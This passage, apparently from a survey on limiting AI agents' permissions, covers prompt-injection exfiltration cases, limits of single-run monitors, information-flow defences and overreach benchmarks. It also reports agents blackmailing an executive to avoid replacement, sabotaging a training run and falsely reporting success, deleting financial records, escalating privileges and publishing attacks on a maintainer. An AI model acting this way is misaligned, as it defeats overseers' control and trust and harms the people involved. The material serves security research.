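Attack success rates are a poor measure of this kind of harm. Shi and colleagues left two such attacks out of Progent's results. According to Garby and colleagues, one of the two attacks counted as successful in CaMeL's original evaluation was a false positive. The agent had quoted hotel reviews word for word, and AgentDojo's scoring program counted the quotation as a recommendation. A system can have an attack success rate of zero on the benchmark and still recommend whichever hotel plants the most persuasive text.

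For some requests, it can help to have ordinary code make the choice. If the user wants the cheapest hotel within a kilometre of the station, the reader can extract each hotel's price and distance, and code can pick the hotel. Planted text can then only falsify a price or distance, and the user may notice a false price when booking. This doesn't work if the user asks for somewhere charming, because a model then has to judge the hotels from their descriptions, which include the planted text.

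## Permitted actions that cause harm in combination

A misdirected payment does its damage in one call, so a permission check can at least examine the harmful call. Other harms take several calls, each of which the user would willingly allow. Schneider, Faujdar and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Multi-Tool AI Agent Chains With Dynamic, Real-Time Compositional Policies*, describe one tool that reads files and another that makes web requests, each of which passes its own security check. An agent with both can read an internal document and post it to a server outside the company.

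A check that evaluates each call separately allows "read, then send" whenever it allows both reading and sending. Reach(P) then contains every ordering of the calls in A(P), and there are soon too many combinations for anyone to review. Schneider and colleagues' test catalogue has only 32 tools, but these form 992 ordered pairs and 4,960 sets of three.

Narrowing each permission helps if the task is predictable. An agent that looks up exchange rates needs a web client that can reach only one site. But an agent doing open-ended research needs access to most of the web. Even a client that can only fetch pages can send data out, because the address it requests can contain text from a document the agent has read.

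Schneider and colleagues cite a study of 20 open-source agent applications in which 302 of 365 confirmed vulnerabilities required more than one tool. The study's method was designed to find multi-tool flaws, so their true share may be lower.

### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

One response is to restrict which permissions an agent may have together. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warns against combining access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. If an agent has all three, a prompt injection can make it fetch private data and send it out. Removing any one of them prevents this kind of theft.

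A single tool can let an agent read untrusted text, access private data and send data out. GitHub's official connector let an agent read both public issues, which anyone can write, and private code repositories. The agent could also create pull requests, which are proposed code changes that outsiders may be able to see. Willison notes that vendors usually fix such holes by blocking the way data gets out, but that nobody does this for users who assemble their own set of tools. He advises those users to avoid combining all three abilities.

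Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) extends the idea beyond data theft. Within one session, an agent should have at most two of these properties: it processes untrustworthy input, it can access sensitive systems or private data, and it can change things or communicate externally. A person or another reliable check should supervise any agent that needs all three. Meta gives examples of the trade-offs involved in each choice.

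| Restricted property | Meta's example | What the agent can no longer do freely |
|---|---|---|
| Untrustworthy input | A coding agent on internal systems, with its sources filtered by author | Read outside material that nobody has cleared |
| Sensitive access | A research assistant in a browser without saved logins | Use the user's accounts |
| Changes and communication | A travel assistant that asks before each booking or payment | Book a trip unattended |

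The assistant paying the 100-dollar bill has all three properties, because an attacker may have altered the bill, the bank account is sensitive and a payment changes the account balance. The Rule of Two therefore requires supervision. Willison's trifecta doesn't cover a misdirected payment, since the attacker can take the money without learning any private data.

In *Inside the lethal trifecta*, an article for the security company Sophos, McKerchar argues that the agents people most want have all three properties. He has seen pilot projects fail because tight constraints left the agent with too little to do. A strict list of permitted web destinations would avoid the trifecta, but someone has to update the list for every new service, and an agent that does research can't work within it.

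Meta says its rule doesn't cover an agent's own mistakes, excessive privileges, spam or misinformation in an answer. PocketOS, for instance, lost its data without any attacker. The rule also applies to one session at a time, but McKerchar warns that planted text can enter an agent's long-term memory and affect every later session. A developer following the rule would have to treat that memory as untrustworthy input too.

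### Limits that depend on past access

The Rule of Two allows an agent to change configuration partway through a session. It might browse the web first, then lose the ability to communicate when it opens internal systems. Security researchers have long studied rules under which past access limits future access. The best-known example is the Chinese Wall model, which David Brewer and Michael Nash published in 1989 for financial consultants. A consultant may start with any client's files, but after reading one bank's files may still open an oil company's and not a rival bank's. The model also restricts writing, so that one consultant can't copy a bank's secrets to a place where a consultant for its rival could read them.

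The same principle can stop the leak in the file-reader example if the agent loses access to the web client once it opens a private document. This rule fits the earlier definition of a policy, because P depends on the calls made so far.

It would also be useful to know in advance whether a set of permissions can ever lead to a leak. In 1976, Michael Harrison, Walter Ruzzo and Jeffrey Ullman modelled a system as a table of each user's rights over each object, with commands that can change the rights or create new users and objects. They proved that no general procedure can determine, for every such system, whether a given right could ever leak to someone who shouldn't have it. The commands can imitate any computer program, so a procedure that always answered correctly could also determine whether any program eventually stops, which is known to be impossible.

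This result matters more when agents can create accounts, share folders or approve each other's access. Designers can restrict the commands until the question becomes answerable, and if an agent's permissions never change, no right can leak. But even fixed permissions don't stop data from being copied. In Miller and Shapiro's example, Alice can send Bob a copy of a file that he has no right to open.

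### Labels that follow the data

Information-flow tracking deals with copying by labelling data and anything derived from it, as CaMeL does for the variables in its plan. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, apply it to agents that decide their next step as they go. Their system, FIDES, labels each piece of data with the people who may read it and with whether its source is trusted. If the agent combines x and y, only people allowed to read both may read the result:

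Readers(x and y together) = Readers(x) ∩ Readers(y).

Data derived from two sources is untrusted if either source is untrusted. A call may send data d to a set of recipients R only if every recipient is allowed to read d, or R ⊆ Readers(d).

Suppose the internal document is labeled so that only Ann and Ben may read it. Once the agent has read it, whatever the model writes next gets the same label, because there is no precise way to tell which parts of its input influenced the output. The agent can email a summary to Ben, but the check blocks a web request to an outside server because the server's owner is not an allowed reader. The check works whether an attacker caused the request or the agent made a mistake. But it depends on accurate labels, so a private document marked as public would get through.

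A second rule in FIDES allows consequential actions, such as sending email, only when the decision to act came from trusted material. With suitable policies, FIDES stopped every prompt injection attack in AgentDojo, but some attacks succeeded when the policy checks were off, so the labels give no protection unless a rule uses them.

The timing of the check matters when one tool both reads data and sends it. *APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that reads a confidential ledger and emails it to an outsider in a single call. The agent has read nothing secret before the call, so a check based on the agent's current label would allow it. The APPA system works out what the label would become if the call ran and blocks the call before the tool reads the ledger.

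### Legitimate work that labels block

Labels normally only become more restrictive during a session. Suppose a user asks the model to summarize recent emails about a project and send the summary to the user's manager. The emails come from outside, so they are untrusted. Once the model has read them, the second rule stops it from sending the summary, even if no email contains an attack. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier studies which found that such defences reduced task completion on AgentDojo by up to 30%.

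Schneider and colleagues' system is stricter, because it also checks combinations of tools before the session starts. Each tool has a policy stating how sensitive its data is, whether it sends data out and where on the network it may run. The system merges these policies by taking the strictest value of each limit. It has to check all the tools together, because three tools may have no network zone in common even if each pair shares one.

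In the default mode, every tool must also have clearance for the most sensitive data in the chain. This mode blocked 79.2% of pairs and 95.5% of triples among the catalogue's 16 policies. A looser mode without that requirement blocked 42.5% and 60.5%. These figures depend on how the researchers classified their tools, and they are weak evidence of how many real tasks would fail. Both modes reject any chain that combines the email policy with another policy, so an agent that can send email can't also read a file or a wiki page.

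The main way to complete tasks that these restrictions would otherwise block is to keep untrusted text away from the main model, which makes the decisions. Like CaMeL, FIDES can store the text in a variable and have a separate model without tools process it, which is enough for forwarding or summarising emails. But if the next call depends on what the text says, as when the agent must carry out a to-do list, the main model may have to read it, and the labels then restrict its later calls.

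APPA handles some of these cases by starting a temporary copy of the agent. If a support agent needs details from a public bug report, for example, the copy reads the report and may return only a ticket number, a severity from a fixed list and a component name. As with CaMeL's reader model, an attacker could falsify one of these values but couldn't pass the main agent a new instruction.

When APPA blocks a call, it suggests ways to proceed, such as completing a required earlier step or getting approval for that one call. On 20 office scenarios designed by the APPA team, an agent using one OpenAI model completed 88% of runs. The completion rate fell to 56.5% without the temporary copies and 35% without the suggested remedies, though no attack succeeded in any of these versions. Agents can evidently recover much of the work that strict labels block, at least in scenarios designed to test recovery.

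Kolluri and colleagues argue that comparing a labelled agent with an unchecked one is unfair, because many real products ask a person before each consequential action. They counted the approvals that agents running OpenAI's o3-mini needed for the AgentDojo tasks they completed. An agent that asked before every consequential action needed an average of 48.2 approvals across the whole set of tasks. Adding basic labels reduced this to 32.4, and FIDES reduced it to 18.8, with little change in the share of tasks completed. Tracking data can therefore reduce the approval fatigue that finer permissions create.

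The study's own agent, Prudentia, knows the policies and plans around them. It completed 59.1% of tasks with no approvals, compared with 50.1% for FIDES. It can also ask the user to endorse a piece of text as trusted. For an email listing ten tasks, one endorsement can replace ten approvals. But that endorsement would also cover an eleventh task that an attacker had added, so the user has to read the whole email carefully. The study assumed that people would stop every attack they were asked about, but the tests of human reviewers make that hard to believe.

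### Matching copied text

*AGATE* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) takes a less sweeping approach. The system records fragments of what the agent reads and looks for them in calls that cross a protected boundary. In one scenario, an agent receives maintenance instructions to copy a "deployment check" value from a local file into a DNS record, an entry in the internet's public address system. The value is actually a server's secret credential, and whoever controls the domain can read it. Without AGATE, agents on both platforms tested put the value in the DNS update. AGATE's rules would match the copied value, but Zhang and colleagues only analyzed this case and did not run it with blocking on.

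Text matching avoids restricting everything the agent does after it reads sensitive data, but it still interferes with ordinary work. In six of 11 harmless file-processing scenarios, AGATE denied at least one call. Five of the eight denials blocked legitimate reuse of a file's contents, and two came from mistaken matches on file names.

It also misses data that changes form. In a mailbox-cleaning test, AGATE denied a call, but the agent rewrote the arguments and a later call reached the permanent-deletion tool. An agent could likewise translate or paraphrase a document before sending it. FIDES would keep the original label on the translation because it assumes that everything the model has read may affect what it writes.

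### A leak visible only across two runs

FIDES tracks the data in each call, but the agent's choice of call can also reveal information. Costa and colleagues say that FIDES doesn't stop such leaks. Stopping them would essentially mean forbidding any publicly visible action after the agent has read something secret.

*Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) shows why a better check wouldn't solve this problem. In their example, a user asks an assistant to find a time for a team meeting and lets it share when the user is free or busy. The calendar also shows why the user is busy, which the assistant isn't allowed to reveal.

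Suppose an assistant runs twice on a calendar with the same free slots. In the first run, one of the busy slots is an ordinary meeting, and the assistant offers 10 o'clock. In the second, that slot is a confidential job interview, and the assistant offers 11 o'clock. Both times offered are free, and neither message mentions an interview. But if the interview caused the change, the assistant has let private information affect what it discloses.

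To state the rule exactly, let low(t) be the declared purpose and other permitted inputs in run t. Let D(t) be the part of the private context that the purpose allows the agent to use, which here is the pattern of free and busy slots. Let out(t) be what the agent discloses. For every two runs t and t′, the policy requires that

if low(t) = low(t′) and D(t) = D(t′), then out(t) = out(t′).

The calendar runs break this rule, because only the hidden reason and the offered time differ. The proof that a monitor watching one run at a time can't catch the violation is short:

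1. A run always agrees with itself, so any run taken alone satisfies the policy.
2. A monitor with no false alarms never flags a run that satisfies the policy.
3. It therefore flags no single run, including either of the two calendar runs.

This holds however capable the monitor is and however much of the run it can see. But the result depends heavily on how the proof defines a false alarm. If a monitor flagged the interview run because the interview really had changed the offer, that would still be a false alarm under the proof's definition. A company might accept such alarms to protect its secrets. Pandey and colleagues say that a single-run monitor can stop these leaks by blocking every disclosure after the agent reads unauthorized context, but it would then block harmless disclosures too.

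The example also shows that defining harm as a set H of harmful sequences misses some harms. Neither calendar run belongs in H, because offering a free time is what the user asked for. The harm lies in how the agent's behaviour varies between situations.

The leak in this example is small. A choice between two times reveals at most one bit of information, and the recipient learns nothing from it without some idea of how the assistant chooses. A choice among more times, or many meetings with the same person, could reveal more.

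Comparing runs is also harder in practice than in the example, because a language model may offer different times by chance. An auditor would need many runs with each hidden reason to see whether the pattern of offers changes with the reason. Pandey and colleagues prove that no finite number of runs can settle this with certainty for every possible agent.

### Tests on judges and agents

Pandey and colleagues had nine language models judge the actions in the calendar example one at a time. Each model reviewed ten versions of the scenario three times each. Eight models never blocked anything. The ninth, Kimi-K2.6, blocked an action in three of 30 runs, but it also did so in one of 30 harmless controls. All nine blocked an obvious attack every time.

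When the same models saw both runs together, eight recognised the violation in all 30 repetitions and Llama-4-Maverick did so in 17. The result was predictable, since a judge that sees only one offer of a free time has no reason to object.

The researchers also examined the designs of six existing safeguards, including CaMeL and FIDES, but did not run them. They found that none compares one run with another.

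A separate experiment tested a kind of over-disclosure that a check on one run can catch. An agent shared calendar information in several steps, each of which was allowed, but the total could exceed what the user had agreed to share. With no guard, an agent using the small open model Qwen3-30B shared too much in 22 of 60 runs. A guard that compared each action with the task's purpose only reduced this to 20. Another guard kept a running total of what had been shared, much as a limit on the number of uses does. It reduced the number to zero and blocked none of the harmless runs. Gemma-4, another open model, never shared too much, even without a guard.

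The researchers then looked for the two-run leak in Claude Sonnet 4.6, changing only the hidden reason between runs. They found no leak in 80 runs, which puts the likely rate below 3.7% for the tasks they tested. Their first analysis had seemed to show one, but the agent had offered the same times in both conditions, and the analysis program had picked up an irrelevant difference in wording. Sonnet 4.6 also passed two smaller tests of ten runs each, one on planted instructions and one on sharing more than the user had agreed to.

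The tested agent did not commit the violation that no single-run check can catch. Pandey and colleagues warn that this result came from the model's behaviour and may not hold for its successor.

Hiding the unauthorized context from the agent is more dependable. If the calendar tool returns only free and busy times, the agent never learns about the interview and can't base its offer on it. This is ordinary scoping, applied to what the agent reads. It prevents the leak in the strict sense, which no monitor of single runs could do without false alarms. But the agent also can't use the hidden information helpfully, for example by leaving the user time to recover after the interview.

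### Permissions spread across several agents

Dangerous combinations can still arise when a company divides permissions among agents to avoid them. If one agent can read private files and write to a shared folder, and another can read that folder and browse the web, the two together can send a private document out. Each agent might satisfy the Rule of Two even though the pair does not.

Willison's *21 posts tagged "lethal-trifecta"* describes how the security firm PromptArmor showed that permitted actions can combine to cause harm in Antigravity, Google's programming tool. A web page posing as an integration guide contained instructions in one-pixel type. The instructions led the Gemini model to collect credentials and code from the user's workspace, then send them to a malicious site through a browser subagent, a helper agent that visits web pages.

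Parisel (2026), in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, proposes looking for such combinations before deployment. The method draws an arrow from agent U to agent V if U can write to something that V reads, or if the two can exchange messages, provided that the connection scores above a chosen threshold. It then treats U as having not only its own permissions but also those of every agent that it can reach by following the arrows:

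Effective permissions of U = A(U) together with A(V) for every V reachable from U.

This also covers an agent that can't open a sensitive file but can approve another agent's access to it. A review of the first agent's own permissions could easily miss that power. The method is deliberately cautious and counts a path between two agents even though the path doesn't prove that either can make the other do anything. In a company where most agents exchange messages, a low threshold could make almost every agent appear to have every permission.

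A high threshold can instead miss harmful pairs of agents. The score depends mainly on how far apart the agents' resources are in the company's structure. Two agents whose resources are all in the finance department can score at most 1/4, while connections between departments can score up to 1. A threshold of 1/2 would therefore miss a pair of finance agents that could together expose everyone's salaries to colleagues who shouldn't see them. Parisel leaves the choice of threshold to the company and gives a worked example but does not test the method on real agents.

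Permissions can also combine over time. In another of Zhang and colleagues' scenarios, an agent copies records from an outside file into its saved history, including a forged user approval. Agents on both platforms made the copy when AGATE wasn't running. A later session could treat the forged record as permission to make a payment, although the researchers did not test that step. Catching the forgery would require a label showing that the record came from an outside file, so the label has to stay with the record in storage. Peters-Gill and colleagues' cooperating agents also failed because a label was lost, in their case between one agent and the next.

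## Mistakes and overreach within granted permissions

Defences against planted text don't help in cases like the PocketOS deletion, where the harm depends on how the agent uses its access when the request leaves it a choice. Three research teams measured this behaviour in 2026, using ordinary tasks and no attacks.

### Looking up more than the request needs

A user who asks a banking agent for an account balance needs one tool call. The agent may also fetch recent transactions, savings and card details. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *OVERACT*, counted such extra calls in 720 test requests across eight fields, including banking, healthcare and travel. The agent had six tools in each field. Annotators read each request literally and marked the smallest set of tools that would answer it. The main score is

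scope inflation = tools called ÷ tools needed.

All seven models tested, from four Chinese developers, called more tools than they needed. Scores ranged from 1.18 for DeepSeek-v3 to 2.39 for its successor DeepSeek-v4-Pro and averaged about 1.7. DeepSeek-v3 also missed more of the needed tools than any other model, so its low score is not a sign of restraint.

The wording of the request mattered most. Each request came in a precise, a moderate and a vague version, all with the same tools marked as needed. Agents made almost no extra calls for the precise versions, but called 2.7 times as many tools as necessary for the vague ones. That comparison slightly overstates the agents' overreach, because a vague request can reasonably justify a wider search. People who judged a sample of the extra calls found 93% unwanted for precise requests and 64% for vague ones.

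Zhang and colleagues explain the pattern with a simple model of costs. Let θ be the probability that the request needs a certain tool, c₁ the cost of leaving out a needed call and c₂ the cost of making an unneeded one. Making the call is worthwhile if θ × c₁ > (1 − θ) × c₂, which is the same as

θ > c₂ / (c₁ + c₂).

An agent that treats a missing answer as nine times as bad as a needless lookup will make any call with more than a 10% chance of being useful. A policy's author makes a similar comparison when deciding whether to grant a permission, but may consider a needless look at someone's medical records much worse than the agent does. The researchers offer this as an interpretation and don't claim that the models make such calculations.

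Some instructions helped much more than others. Listing the exact tools the agent could use brought scope inflation down to 0.96, even though no program enforced the list, and agents still made 95% of the needed calls. But whoever writes such a list has to know the right tools in advance. When the researchers added unnecessary tools to it, extra calls rose roughly in proportion.

Telling agents to ask for clarification reduced scope inflation to 1.09, but they made only 74% of the needed calls, partly because the benchmark counted a question as no call. Having agents restate the user's intent first didn't help.

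The researchers also had agents justify each planned call from the user's words and then remove any they couldn't. On moderate and vague requests, this cut scope inflation from 2.28 to 1.68, but the share of needed calls also fell from 94% to 89%. Asking for justifications without the removal step raised scope inflation slightly, to 2.42.

A permission check could have stopped most of these calls. An agent allowed to read only the balance can't fetch the transactions, so fine-grained scoping would fail to prevent the harm from extra lookups only when the request is too vague for anyone to write a narrower policy.

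### Choosing a more powerful tool

*When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, June 2026) introduced ToolPrivBench, which tests whether agents pick needlessly powerful tools. Each scenario offers six tools, any of which could do the job alone. Three have ordinary powers, and three have more than the job requires. An ordinary tool fails the first time the agent tries it, with a temporary fault such as a lost connection, and works the second time. The more powerful tools work the first time.

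In one run, a user asked the agent, running on the small open model Qwen3-4B, to enrol a student in a biology course. The first tool returned an error message saying that its service was briefly unavailable and that the agent should retry. The agent instead used an administrator's tool that skips every enrolment check. The student had met the entry requirements, so the result was correct, but the run would have looked just as successful if the student had not met them.

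Rates of needless escalation ranged from under 10% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 to 64.9% for Qwen3-8B. Even the better models were more likely to escalate after failures. GPT-5.2 started with a powerful tool in only five of the 544 scenarios, but switched to a powerful tool in 13 scenarios after trying one ordinary tool and in 35 after trying two.

Ordinary tools probably fail less often in real work than in this test, and a person might also use an administrator's tool after two ordinary ones failed. Yang and colleagues excluded errors such as "permission denied", so it is unclear whether a permission refusal has the same effect as a lost connection. If it does, a strict policy could push agents towards whatever broader access they still have.

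Training a model to refuse harmful requests did little to reduce needless escalation. One such method cut the harmfulness score of Ministral-8B from 67.4% to 10.5% on a separate benchmark, but the model's rate of needless escalation fell only from 68.8% to 62.5%. For Qwen2.5-7B, that rate rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. This isn't very surprising, since enrolling a student is a harmless request that gives the model nothing to refuse.

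An instruction to prefer weaker tools and retry them before escalating reduced the rate, but by less once the ordinary tools had failed. Training aimed at the problem worked better. The researchers first gave models examples of restrained behaviour, then rewarded them for finishing with ordinary tools and penalised early escalation, which lowered Qwen3-8B's rate to 27.0%. The training scenarios followed the same design as the test, so the improvement may be smaller in other settings.

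### Training an agent to use less access

The August study, *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (Tu and Tu, 2026), mainly raises the question of how well such training carries over. MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a standard way to connect agents to tools. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, on 1,500 tasks in which it ran real commands inside a closed environment.

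A program scored every action from 0 to 1 on six counts: changing data, running code, reaching outside the environment, reading secrets, affecting many things at once and leaving lasting changes. Each task had its own allowance on each count. For each count, the excess is

max(highest score in the run − allowance, 0).

If the task is to read a bug report and suggest a fix, for example, the agent has no allowance for changing files, so an edit counts as excess even if it fixes the bug. During training, completing the task raised the model's reward, and excess access lowered it, even when the environment blocked the attempt.

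On 500 new tasks, the share of runs that succeeded without excess access rose from 64.4% to 98.5% after training. Most of that gain came from the trained model succeeding in 879 more of the 2,896 runs. The number of successes that involved excess access fell by 109, from 132 to 23, which is a large proportional drop, but the original model rarely overreached on these tasks. Tu and Tu also chose the best of three training runs, and the other two did about 12 percentage points worse on a smaller set of tasks.

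ToolPrivBench was a harder test because the researchers had not designed their first 1,500 tasks around it. The table gives the share of its scenarios in which the model used a more powerful tool than it needed.

| Version of the model | Usual prompt | Prompt asking for least privilege |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 45.2% | 41.2% |
| After 1,500 tasks | 45.0% | 37.9% |
| After 400 more, half of them modelled on ToolPrivBench | 38.1% | 26.7% |

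The first round of training made no difference until the prompt also asked for restraint. Even after a second round aimed at this kind of test, the model still escalated needlessly in more than a quarter of scenarios. Training also leaves needlessly powerful tools available, and Tu and Tu conclude that it can add to permission checks and isolated environments but can't replace them.

### Blackmail with ordinary email access

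Removing a tool isn't an option when the agent's job requires it. Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment* describes 2025 experiments in which a model played Alex, an email agent at a fictional company. Alex could read all the company's email and send messages without approval, and was instructed to promote American industrial competitiveness. It could learn from the emails that a new executive, Kyle Johnson, would replace it that afternoon with a system that had different goals, and that he was having an affair.

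Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each tried to blackmail Johnson in 96% of runs, and GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta each did so in 80%. In control runs with no planned replacement and no goal conflict, none of the 16 models tested attempted blackmail. Either a threat of replacement or a goal conflict could be enough to produce harmful behaviour. For example, Opus 4 still attempted blackmail in 86% of runs when the replacement shared Alex's goals.

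These rates are weak evidence of how often an agent would do this at work. The researchers rewrote the scenario repeatedly until Claude models misbehaved, and they removed honest alternatives, for instance by making the other executives unreachable. They also put the affair and the shutdown close together in a short set of emails, which may have made the connection between them unusually obvious.

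The experiment is still useful for judging permissions, because Alex made only calls that an email agent needs. It read the mail it was there to read and wrote to a colleague. Limiting recipients to company addresses would not have stopped the message. Johnson had received the email about the affair himself, so a rule that data may go only to people allowed to read it would not have stopped the message either, as long as he was also allowed to read everything else Alex had read. In a companion scenario, the agent leaked military blueprints to a rival company, and a limit on addresses would have blocked that email.

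Instructions reduced both behaviors but did not eliminate them. When the researchers told Claude Opus 4 not to use personal affairs as leverage or disclose confidential information, its blackmail rate fell from 96% to 37%, and its rate of leaking blueprints fell only from 96% to 75%.

### What newer models do

According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has avoided blackmail in this test. A longer technical account, *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), explains why a perfect score should be interpreted with care. The researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on thousands of similar scenarios in which the AI behaved well, but misbehaviour across three tests of this type fell only from 22% to 15%. It fell to about 3% when the examples also explained why the bad option was wrong. A much smaller set of conversations, in which the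 model advised people about their own ethical dilemmas, worked equally well and carried over better to other situations.

Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on scenarios like the test, almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved far more often than Opus 4.5 in situations unlike its training. Later models didn't receive that training, so their scores are better evidence, though their training data could have included published accounts of the blackmail scenario.

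*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes et al., 2026) tested models from six developers in new simulated jobs and still found failures. In one scenario, an agent at an AI lab had objected to an experiment because it believed the training would remove a model's ability to withdraw consent. The project lead overruled the agent and restricted its right to post in the discussion channel, but it could still write files. Gemini 3.1 Pro, acting as the agent, put a file of zeros where the training program looked for saved data. The program then ran normally but changed nothing, and the agent reported success.

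Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered without authorization in 19 of 20 runs and hid it in 11. Claude Opus 4.8 interfered in 5 of 20 runs and GPT-5.5 in 7, but both told the team. The restriction in this scenario narrowed a permission that had little to do with the harm, since the agent lost a way to object openly but kept the access it needed for sabotage.

A second scenario shows why deriving permissions from the user's request isn't enough. The founder of a failing company asks an agent on his laptop to tidy a file of company assets, which includes a line recording 35,000 dollars paid to him personally. GPT-5.5 deleted the line. It tampered with records in 13 of 20 runs, DeepSeek V4 in all 20, Claude Opus 4.8 in one and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in none. A policy written from the founder's request would allow the edit, because he asked for it. In another run, GPT-5.5 made the opposite mistake and wrote to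 the company's investors from the founder's laptop after he had told it to stop.

Lynch and colleagues deliberately looked for failures and adjusted their scenarios against particular models, so their counts are evidence that a behaviour recurs but not a basis for ranking the models. They also mention a case outside the laboratory, in which a volunteer who maintains matplotlib, a widely used program for drawing charts, rejected code that an autonomous agent had submitted. The agent then published a personal attack on him to get the decision reversed, which required only the ordinary permission to publish text. Anthropic likewise found "a willingness to take harmful actions in the narrow pursuit of a task" when it reviewed real security incidents involving its own models.

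### When the only output is advice

An agent can also do damage through a person who trusts it. In March 2026, an engineer at Meta used an internal agent to analyse a technical question another employee had asked on a company forum. According to The Decoder's *A rogue AI agent caused a serious security incident at Meta*, the agent posted a reply there without authorization. A second employee followed its advice, and for nearly two hours employees could open company and user data they had no right to see.

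Meta confirmed the incident to Jyoti Mann, who broke the story in *Inside Meta, a Rogue AI Agent Triggers Security Alert*. The company gave the incident its second-highest severity rating. According to The Verge's *A rogue AI led to a serious security incident at Meta* (2026), the agent's advice was inaccurate, and a spokesperson said that nobody had mishandled user data.

Tighter scoping could have kept the agent off the forum by letting it reply only to the engineer, but the engineer might have passed the advice on anyway. Rules about tool calls can't separate sound technical advice from unsound, and the employee who acted on the advice exposed the data using their own permission. In Miller and Shapiro's terms, the agent had no permission to change who could see the data, but it had some authority to do so through a colleague who had that permission. It would be better to put a check on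 the change itself. For example, Meta could have such changes expire after a few minutes unless a second employee confirms them.

Sometimes an agent's whole output is a single word. Lynch and colleagues asked Claude models to judge transcripts in which another AI had refused its operator's instructions. The correct label was "non-compliant", and the researchers told the models that developers would use transcripts with that label to train future models not to refuse in this way. Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label in 85.6% of its judgements. When the researchers reversed the consequence, so that the wrong label would discourage refusals, the rate fell to 16.7%.

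The refusals concerned two topics, mass surveillance and experiments meant to distress AI systems, which the researchers chose because Claude models often treat them as morally important. Mythos Preview's error rate fell to 6.7% under a stricter definition of the labels, mainly because it often declined to answer. The judge had no tools in this experiment, so there was no permission to narrow. All its influence came from the training process that would rely on its labels.

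### Limiting the size of a permitted harm

If a policy has to allow a call that might be wrong, the remaining option is to limit the damage a wrong call can do. Anthropic recommends human approval for any action with irreversible consequences. Making more actions reversible reduces the need for approval.

Delay is the simplest way to do that. Railway, for example, waits 48 hours before it deletes a volume. Delaying emails by an hour would let someone cancel a message such as Alex's, but it would also make urgent messages late.

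Backups make deletion reversible too, provided the agent can't reach them. A backup that the agent's own credential can delete protects against a failed disk but not against the agent, so backups need a separate credential that the agent never holds. They should also include older versions. If an agent writes wrong values into a database for three weeks before anyone notices, last night's copy contains the same errors. Older versions would also have preserved the line that GPT-5.5 deleted from the founder's file.

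Spending caps limit how much money an agent can lose, and rate caps limit how fast it can lose it. A per-payment cap stops a single very large mistake, while a daily cap stops the agent from repeating a small mistake hundreds of times. Neither prevents a single mistake of ordinary size, and a cap set close to normal use will block legitimate work in a busy week.

Rechecking permissions when an action takes effect can catch changes made since it was approved. Suppose an agent schedules a supplier's payment on Monday for Friday, and on Wednesday the company removes the supplier from its approved list. If the policy is checked only on Monday, the payment goes through. It is safer to allow an action only if the policy permits it both when the agent requests it and when it takes effect, based on the facts at each time.

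The sabotaged training run had a gap of this kind. The project had approved one set of data, but the training program loaded whatever file it found in its saved folder without checking it against the approved data. Checking when the file was loaded would have stopped the run. Rechecking doesn't help when the original decision was wrong and nothing has changed since, as when the agent picks the wrong supplier.

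### Ten thousand payments

In this example with invented numbers, a company's agent makes 10,000 payments a year, 9,900 of $100 and 100 of $5,000, for a total of $1,490,000. With no attacker involved, it picks the wrong payee once in 1,000 payments, whatever the amount. The company loses the money unless it can reverse the payment.

If V is the total value of the payments the agent makes and r is the share of wrong payments that the company notices and reverses in time, then

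expected loss = 0.001 × V × (1 − r).

The company considers two measures. The first is a cap of $1,000, which would stop the agent from making the 100 large payments. Staff would make those by hand, and we assume they would make no mistakes. The second is a reversal window, which would hold every payment for two days so that the company could cancel it. We assume the company would notice 60% of wrong payments in that time.

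| Measures in force | Wrong payments expected | Not reversed | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 10 | $1,490 |
| Cap only | 9.9 | 9.9 | $990 |
| Reversal window only | 10 | 4 | $596 |
| Cap and reversal window | 9.9 | about 4 | $396 |

The cap hardly changes the number of mistakes, but it removes a third of the loss, because the few large payments account for a third of the money. It also prevents, in the strict sense, any $5,000 mistake by the agent, since those payments are no longer in Reach(P). The window prevents no mistakes. It reduces the average loss more than the cap does here only because the company is assumed to notice 60% of errors within two days, which may be optimistic. Companies often learn of a wrong payment when the right payee complains, which could take a month. If the company noticed only 10% in time, the window alone would leave a loss of $1,341, and the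 cap would be the better choice.

An agent can also make the same mistake many times in a row. Suppose that instead of scattered mistakes, a fault at one such company in 100 each year sends 1,000 payments of $100 to the wrong accounts in an afternoon, costing that company $100,000. The average is still ten wrong payments per company per year, and the $1,000 cap blocks none of them because each payment is below it.

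A limit of 100 payments a day would hold that loss to $10,000, if someone notices by the evening. The company makes about 40 payments on an ordinary working day, so the limit would rarely block legitimate payments.

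## How far least privilege carries over from ordinary software

Most of the advice about agent permissions is older than AI agents. Much of it comes from eight design principles that Saltzer and Schroeder set out in 1975, including least privilege. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) applies those principles to agents unchanged. Surapani and colleagues also keep the principles, but find that the assumptions behind older access controls hold less well for agents. With an agent, the user makes a request, a model chooses the action, other software holds the credential and an outside service does the work, so it is harder to tell whose permission counts.

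Saltzer and Schroeder called their principles warnings, not absolute rules. They wrote that nobody knew how to build a large system without security flaws, so a designer who broke a principle should look harder at that part of the design. Six of the eight principles directly concern what an agent may do.

### Six principles from 1975

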